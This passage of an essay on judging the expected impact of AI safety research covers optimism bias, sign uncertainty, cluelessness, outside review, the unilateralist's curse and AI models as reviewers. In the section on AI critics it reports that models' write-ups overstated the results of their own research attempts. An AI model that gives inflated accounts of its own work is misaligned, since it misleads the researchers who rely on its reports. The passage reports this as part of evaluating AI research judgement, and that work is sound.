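Psychologists have good evidence that people are too optimistic about their own projects, though most of it concerns time rather than impact. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days. People did not underestimate how long others would take, and the bias disappeared when the experimenters had them relate their predictions to their own past experience. If P overruns by the same proportion, it takes about 20 months instead of a year, and its 18 microdooms per year of work fall to 11.

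People may be optimistic about deadlines because they fail to imagine what could go wrong. Wishful thinking also seems to play a part. In a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald, people who could earn money by finishing a task quickly made more optimistic predictions. Estimates of impact seem prone to optimism too. The more closely Karnofsky's team at GiveWell examined an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unjustified optimism it found.

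*The Research Optimist's Defense* (Benjamin and Kimmelman, 2016) considers how unrealistic optimism in research might be defended. One possible defence is that few people would attempt hard problems if they saw the odds clearly. That is a reason to be optimistic while doing a project, but not while choosing one. A researcher can try to keep this optimism out of the choice by writing down her estimates before she becomes attached to a project, and by using the results of her past projects as the prior for the next one.

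### Karnofsky's 49 percent and Clifton's resignation

The errors discussed so far mostly change how good a project looks, but larger errors can hide that it does harm. Two people with long experience of the field have talked openly about sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a project does more good than harm.

In an interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether one could be 60 percent confident that a well-defined safety project was beneficial, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", and that they moved closer to 50/50 as people discovered more considerations. He could think of many ways for safety work to backfire. For example, a good researcher might annoy the wrong person at the wrong time. A forum post reported that Karnofsky saw a 49 percent chance that his actions were making things worse, but he didn't give that number.

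He was talking about effects on the whole long-run future. Wiblin suggested that 60 to 40 was reasonable for alignment and security work judged 20 to 50 years later, and Karnofsky broadly agreed that a narrower aim justifies more confidence. Wiblin also thought that any given piece of work would most likely make no difference. The research group Rethink Priorities makes a similar assumption in a model that compares ways of doing good. The model's default is a 96.4 percent chance that a small alignment project has no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that the effect is good, so the overall chance of harm is about 1 percent.

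Karnofsky still called safety work a great cause and was excited to work in it. Nearly even odds of a good or bad outcome can yield a large expected value if the stakes are high enough. Suppose R has a 51 percent chance of averting 1,000 microdooms and a 49 percent chance of adding 1,000. Its expected value is 510 − 490 = 20 microdooms averted, the same as in the original estimate. But no researcher can tell a 51 percent chance of a good outcome from a 49 percent chance, and at 49 percent the expected value is −20.

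The whole field can be more likely to do net good than any single project in it. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51 percent chance of doing some good and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm, together they have a 98 percent chance of doing more good than harm. Karnofsky accepted this when Wiblin asked about doubling every kind of safety work at once. The calculation fails if the projects share a mistake, such as all giving companies false confidence in the same way, because more projects then add more of the same harm.

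Jesse Clifton's doubts went further and led him to step down in January 2025 as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether such work increases or decreases expected suffering. The other researchers on the conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but still thought the work should continue.

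Clifton planned to divide his time between helping with the transition and making grants at a foundation, where he would lead the work on animal welfare. He thought his overall views were more likely to justify animal welfare work, but was unsure whether cluelessness undermined that as well. A commenter disagreed with the premise, arguing that an action's effects over the first 100 years or so are a good approximation of its total effects.

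Karnofsky thinks the odds are slightly better than even, which is enough to justify acting when a great deal is at stake. Clifton, however, thinks the evidence does not support any particular odds, so there is no expected value to act on.

### What it means to be clueless

Not every unknown effect causes this problem. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. Those children will do far more good or harm than the help itself. These effects are unlikely to cancel out in reality, but the helper has no reason to think they are more likely to be good if she helps than if she walks on. They therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping, and the helper can decide based on what she can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

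Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children's lives, which affects population size for generations. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population, and they are too different in kind to cancel out. P is similar, because monitoring makes AI systems safer to use but also makes developers more willing to use them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

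One way to model complex cluelessness is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose R will either avert 1,000 microdooms or add 1,000, and the chance that it averts them is between 45 and 55 percent. Its expected value is then between −100 and +100 microdooms averted. Greaves compares several rules for choosing with such ranges. The most permissive allows any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. Compared with a small project that is sure to avert 5 microdooms, R is better at some probabilities and worse at others, so the rule allows either.

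Greaves thinks this doesn't fully explain why cluelessness is uncomfortable, because it makes the choice seem like one between two identical meals. She also points out that ordinary decisions have the same structure. Someone choosing a job or deciding whether to have children faces strong reasons on both sides and has no formula for weighing them, yet most people still decide. Either people who worry about cluelessness in charity worry too much, or something other than competing reasons explains their discomfort.

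### Choosing anyway

The simplest response is to settle on a best guess and act on it. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. Doing nothing also has consequences, and a researcher who refuses to estimate them still has to decide how to spend her year. But Greaves also confessed to "profound discomfort" at making bold estimates of effects on the distant future with so little evidence. A best guess is most useful when the range of reasonable guesses lies mostly on one side of zero. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that work on AI risk meets this standard. They thought no reasonable probability would put its expected benefit as low as one life saved per $100,000. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, reply that this is far too confident, because even if people know that extinction would be bad, the path from today's research to extinction or survival is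 so complicated that the research might make extinction more likely.

A more cautious researcher could look for a project that does good under many assumptions. Planners who face deep uncertainty, for instance about water supplies or defence, often work this way. The table shows the net values on four views of the three projects and of U, a small project that documents known failures of monitoring methods.

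| View | P | Q | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 18 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Monitoring gives developers false confidence, so P's harm is 50 instead of 4 | −5 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Companies use audits to fend off regulation, so R's harm is 35 instead of 5 | 18 | 12 | −4 | 5 |
| Faster AI progress is three times as harmful | 14 | −24 | 12 | 5 |

P, Q and R each do harm on one view, and only U does good on all four. If the views are equally likely, U's average is 5 and R's is 12, so a researcher who chooses U over R gives up 7 microdooms of expected impact for the assurance that she is not doing harm. That assurance also depends on which views she lists. She could easily imagine another on which U does harm too, for instance by teaching someone how to defeat a monitor. Requiring a project to do good on every imaginable view would exclude every project, so she has to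 leave out the implausible views, and deciding which ones are implausible again takes a best guess. The method is still useful for finding the assumption that a project depends on most.

Once she knows that assumption, she may be able to test it. If R has a 51 percent chance of averting 1,000 microdooms and a 49 percent chance of adding 1,000, even weak evidence is very valuable. Suppose an investigation would identify R as good or harmful with 60 percent accuracy, and she would do P, worth 18 microdooms, if the result was "harmful". Her expected value would rise from 20 to 119 microdooms, not counting the time and money spent on the investigation. Such evidence may exist for effects in the next few years. For example, she could find out whether developers gave their systems longer tasks after earlier monitoring tools came out, or whether companies cited past audits when they lobbied against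 new rules. For the distant future, nobody has a test with 60 percent accuracy, and thinking harder may not help. Karnofsky said that whenever he returned to a particular intervention, he had new thoughts about whether it was good or bad.

One commenter on the donation calculator similarly advised newcomers not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it. The commenter thought such an explanation mattered more than adjusting a model's inputs.

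The researcher can also delay steps that cannot be undone, such as publication. She can first build P and test it with a few trusted evaluators. If P would be useful for five years and its effects are spread evenly, waiting six months loses a tenth of its value, or 1.8 microdooms. The delay is worthwhile if there is a 10 percent chance of discovering in the meantime that publication would do 20 microdooms of net harm, because avoiding that harm is worth 2 microdooms in expectation. Karnofsky warned that keeping options open is less safe when someone else will choose among them. For example, a law that lets a government either concentrate or spread out control of AI is not neutral, because a future government may choose badly.

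The remaining response is to suspend judgement. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people should sometimes refuse to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely. A researcher who does this cannot justify R by its effect on the long-run future, and needs some other reason to choose it. Suspending judgement gives her no reason to stop working, because doing nothing is just as hard to evaluate as doing R.

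Kollin and colleagues offer such a reason with bracketing, which means setting aside the people for whom the effect of a choice is unclear and deciding on the basis of everyone else. In their example, a donor can pay for malaria nets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, or for a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 30 percent if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if the nets increase the population. The wish is then worth 6 in total and the nets between −60 and 15, so the donor cannot say which is better. A donor who uses bracketing sets aside the future and compares 10 with 1, which favours the nets.

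Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so a person who follows it might pay for a series of swaps and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying bracketing to whole sequences of choices. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to improve the distant future.

For AI safety, the conclusion depends on when the catastrophe might happen. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 present lives, so a researcher who accepts Wiblin's odds of 60 to 40 over the next few decades has a strong reason to do P or R even if she sets aside the distant future. But a researcher who feels as clueless about the next few decades as about the distant future lacks that reason, and bracketing would lead her, as it leads Clifton, towards work whose effects she can see sooner.

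## What outside critics can check

A researcher who distrusts her own estimate can show it to other people. The April 2026 donation calculator, which valued a safety career at about $5.1 million a year in donations, is a useful test of how much this helps, because its mistakes and their corrections are public.

### A figure nobody could trace

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) attributed a 0.75 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The AI model Claude had helped to find the sources. The post appeared on 8 April, and seven people commented over the next four weeks. Several praised it, but none questioned the figure.

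On 18 May a member of Samotsvety, who comments as jackc, pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25 percent and that even its least worried member had given more than 0.75 percent. The post also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AGI would arrive, but no such forecast exists. jackc had found several online articles that made the same mistake while linking to the group's real forecast, from 2023.

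Hazem could not say where the 0.75 had come from. A notice at the top of the post now says that other numbers are probably wrong too, and that the post should be taken only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. It advises calculator users to enter their own numbers.

The calculator's result is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, so using 25 percent multiplies it by 33. If nothing else changes, the career is worth about $450 million in donations instead of $13.6 million. The mistake had made safety work look worse, so the post's conclusion that it beats donating still holds. jackc thought the post "basically still holds up" but had not looked at all of its other sources. jackc had also separately reached a figure close to the calculator's corrected one. Anyone could have looked up Samotsvety's forecast in those 40 days, but the person who noticed the error already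 knew the correct figure.

### What shows from outside

Arithmetic is the easiest thing to check, though few people check it. According to Hazem's post, lowering the effect of research from 5 to 3 percent per doubling reduces the result to $1 million a year. If the result is proportional to this input, as the post's description implies, it should fall only to about $3 million, which no commenter pointed out.

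*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) contains another slip. To show how one might value a governance research group, Sempere supposed a 12 percent chance of AGI before 2030, a 30 percent chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90 percent chance that DeepMind would build it, and a gain of 5 percentage points in the chance that it goes well. He gave the product as 0.081 percent, but these numbers multiply to 0.162 percent. Readers can find the mistake because he wrote out every step, which he saw as the advantage of such estimates over a bare judgement of value.

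Critics are also good at noticing missing effects. About five hours after Hazem's post appeared, the commenter Michael Dickens pointed out its biggest omission, that safety research might do net harm. Hazem had not thought of this, and suggested adding a 10 percent chance that the research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would cut the result by a fifth, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dickens also suspected that work on current models crowds out more important long-term research. Two other commenters noticed that the calculator left out the option of donating to AI safety instead of to GiveWell's charities, so it had not compared the career with the best alternative.

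An outsider can also test whether a counterfactual is self-serving. They can check from the estimate alone whether the researcher has discounted the harm but not the benefit. They can also ask the supposed rivals, since the researcher may not know that another group is about to build a tool like R.

Shared assumptions are much harder to catch. Critics who read the same forum as Hazem may find the calculator's 5 percent per doubling reasonable because they have seen the same comment. Averaging four independent estimates of R's value would halve the typical error from 10 microdooms to 5. But if three quarters of the error variance is shared, averaging reduces the error only to √(75 + 25/4) ≈ 9 microdooms.

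Private information, such as Carlsmith's unpublished alternatives to joining Anthropic, is out of reach altogether.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how common each kind of disagreement is. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers to a proposal, and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. In 17 percent of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one did not know about earlier work, and in 6 percent the text had confused both. A second reader can correct these problems. But 23 percent of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Discussion can reveal these differences without settling them.

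### Judging grants two years later

Once a project is over, a critic can look at what it produced. Sempere (2021) did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* for two rounds of grants, at least two years old, from a fund that supports work on the long-run future. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
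| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he found disappointing but perhaps right for a fund that takes risks. The range in his table is wider and higher. At least 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) met expectations, and the figure rises to 74 percent if all six unknown grants did too. The unknown grants matter because, when he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better, which can help a researcher judge her own chances.

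Even when a grant's output is well documented, its impact can be hard to determine. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, but Sempere could not tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors. The categories also measure success against expectations, so a grant that achieved its aim but sped up AI progress would still count as a success.

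Of the 28 grants, the evaluator left out 5 because he had a conflict of interest from knowing the people too well, and he found too little information to judge another 6.

### Asking researchers what research is worth

Perhaps people who know a field well can judge value directly. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent an hour or two on this.

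The researchers mostly agreed on how to rank the work, but not on how much more valuable some of it was. For one researcher the best work was about 10⁵ times as valuable as the worst, and for another it was more than 10¹² times. They also contradicted themselves. One said that M was twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. That makes M 400 times as valuable as J, but when the researcher compared the two directly in the app, the answer was 33. Another researcher, who had tried hard to be consistent, gave a gap of 10 through one set of comparisons and 50,000 through another.

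One participant said he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because the impact depends on whether particular events follow, such as a funder changing a decision. More time would probably have reduced the contradictions. But the shortfall is a difference in value, so a researcher cannot work out from a ranking, even one that everyone accepts, how much she loses by choosing second best.

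Sempere's later experiment gave people more help. Six researchers estimated the value of nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018, first by pairwise comparison and then by comparing each grant with a reference grant in its category. The same person's 90 percent ranges from the two methods often did not overlap. The participants then saw their two answers side by side, made a best guess, spent an hour in total discussing the grants and guessed again.

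After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, but this is a weak test because wide ranges can overlap even when researchers disagree about whether a grant did any good. For one research group's grant, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from −16 to 54, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100. Sempere counted the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have learned from each other or merely given in to social pressure. He suggested having a separate group make its own estimates.

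Baig and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having two pairs of researchers score the same proposals, with each pair holding its own discussion. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance, and afterwards they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement improved only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, from 59 to 68 percent. Discussion made these confident judgements more reliable but did not give the researchers a general ability to recognise good proposals.

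### When one optimist is enough

Disagreement between judges is more dangerous when any of them can act alone. Suppose five people could each release a tool that would do net harm, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that at least one releases it is:

**1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41 percent**

When any member of a group can act alone, one person's mistake is enough to cause harm, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* people each independently have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as the group grows. The most favourable estimate decides what happens, and the optimizer's curse applies to that estimate.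 In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three remedies. One is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning, although they may still disagree, and the evidence itself is sometimes dangerous to share. Another is for a person acting alone to correct for the chance that she is the most optimistic. Her decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the release, so she should ask whether she would still go ahead knowing that. If project values and estimation errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 5 microdooms, she should act only on an estimate above 2.7 microdooms when one other person could also act, and above 5 when three others could.

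The last remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, by following a law, an existing institution or a majority vote. In the example, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the release less than 1 percent of the time. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine how it would go. Voting helps much less if the five share a mistaken assumption, because they then tend to make the same error. A vote among people able to build Project Q would also lean in its favour, since people who consider capabilities tests harmful may never have learned to build them.

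One funder has done something close to this. In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), Cotra invited applications to Open Philanthropy for work much like Project Q, on measuring what AI agents can do. She expected the work to speed up AI somewhat. Before the launch, she asked 47 senior people in AI risk whether it would do more good than harm, and published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Those 25 would be a majority of the 47 even if all 17 who did not reply were opposed.

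A commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had chosen the respondents, knew who gave which answer and had a lot of influence over funding in their field. These are good reasons to expect that some people softened their answers, but many would have had to do so for the real majority to be against, given the 25 to 1 result.

One respondent thought it seemed fine to fund small training runs but bad to fund a $5 million run to train advanced models in game environments. In July 2024 an outsider, defun, pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants had gone to professors who were themselves developing AI agents. One gave Princeton University just over $1 million for a test of software engineering. This does not show that the money paid for better agents, but respondents could have asked for this kind of check in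 advance.

### The cost of deferring

Bostrom and colleagues raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own proposal. The papers revealed how hopeless the United States' military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also suggest that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse moved them closer to the right amount of independent action.

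Requiring others to agree does the most harm to good ideas that look bad to most people. Suppose each of five researchers has a 40 percent chance of recognising the value of an unusual project. The chance that somebody does it is 92 percent if each can act alone, but only 32 percent if they need a majority. Giving each person a veto is even worse. If any one of five reviewers can block a project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, they will block 41 percent of good projects. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and it is a reason not to drop a project just because a single critic objects.

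*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody from doing something. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that someone who allows for her own fallibility can largely escape it.

Deferring to others makes the most sense for irreversible steps that many people could take. Starting work on P is not such a step, because the researcher can stop and will have lost only time. Publishing P is harder to reverse, and if several teams have built similar methods and held them back, she should take their restraint seriously as evidence against publishing.

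### Why critics get it wrong

Critics have interests too. A colleague may want the researcher for another project, and a grantee may hesitate to criticise a funder. A reviewer who approves a harmful project risks blame, but few people hear about a good project that a reviewer stopped. Sharing reviews can add to this caution. A commenter on Sempere's first experiment cited research in which evaluators who saw each other's reviews weighed weaknesses more heavily than strengths, which made funding more conservative. Another participant replied that a funder could still use the original rankings to allocate part of the money.

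Criticism can also do social harm. Sempere kept his verdicts on individual grantees private, apart from two examples, because a bad review could distress people or lead others to treat them poorly, and he had so little information that some verdicts might be wrong. He thought most of the failures had been reasonable bets. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. But keeping the verdicts private means that other researchers cannot learn from the failures, and the people he judged cannot correct him in public. Critics can also lose friendships and future work by finding fault with colleagues in a small field. Private review before a project starts is easier on everyone, because the researcher can still change her mind without anyone having failed.

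### AI models as critics

An AI model has no career to protect and can review an estimate in minutes. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it does some parts of the review much better than others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight AI research problems, the model decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the problems were fixed in advance, and feedback was quick and easy to verify, none of which is true when judging the impact of a safety project.

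Models did much worse at judging which project is worth doing. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues gave them pairs of safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had expressed a clear and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models' scores could be explained by chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The test used only 92 pairs, so the scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. It did not include Opus 5.5.

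AI models also judge their own research poorly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their methods achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, and their write-ups overstated the results. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study in which AI agents had six days to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The study attributes the failures partly to the agents' poor judgement about what was good enough to publish.

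A researcher can therefore use a model to redo the arithmetic, list effects that the estimate leaves out and suggest tests of its weakest assumption. She should not rely on the model's verdict about whether P is better than R, and if she does ask for one, she should ask again with the projects in the opposite order. Because the 0.75 percent figure cannot be traced to a source, she can also have the model quote the sentence that contains each figure, and then open the page herself.

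### A review before the project starts

A useful review does not take long. Sempere's second experiment cost between 2.6 and 4.9 hours of people's time per grant, which is little compared with a year of work. A researcher choosing between R and P could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the estimate, and the assumptions that the choice depends on, before discussing it with anyone.
2. Ask one person with no stake in the project and one who opposes it to make their own estimates before they see hers.
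3. Discuss the differences, let everyone revise, and keep both sets of numbers.
4. Record which findings would change the decision.
5. Set a date for comparing the predictions with what happened.

A critic with no stake in the project has little reason to want a particular answer, but may not know enough to find hidden problems. An opponent will look hard for harms but may exaggerate them, so the researcher should ask how the project would cause each harm and for evidence that harm has come about that way before.

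On the original estimates, R is worth 20 microdooms and P is worth 18. If everything else stays the same, any one of these findings would put P ahead:

| Assumption about R | Estimate | P is better if it is | Who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.8 | below 0.72 | Groups that could build a similar tool |
| Benefit (microdooms averted) | 30 | below 27.5 | Evaluators who would use it |
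| Acceleration harm (microdooms added) | 5 | above 7.5 | People who have seen companies use audits in lobbying |

These margins are much smaller than the likely errors, so sensible critics may well disagree about the order. If they do, P and R are about equally good as far as anyone can tell, and she can choose the one that suits her better. A finding that R does net harm would deserve much more of her time than another argument about whether its share is 0.7 or 0.8.

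Nobody will observe a microdoom, so the predictions worth scoring are about nearer events, such as whether two outside evaluators use R within a year or a rival releases a similar tool. A simple score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. She can learn little about her judgement from one result, but after 20 or 30 she can see whether she is regularly too hopeful. Written forecasts would also have helped Sempere, who sometimes found the fund's reasons for a grant opaque.

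She should also score the critics' predictions. If P's opponent correctly predicted that developers would respond to earlier monitoring tools by giving their systems longer tasks, the opponent's estimate of P's harm deserves more weight than hers.
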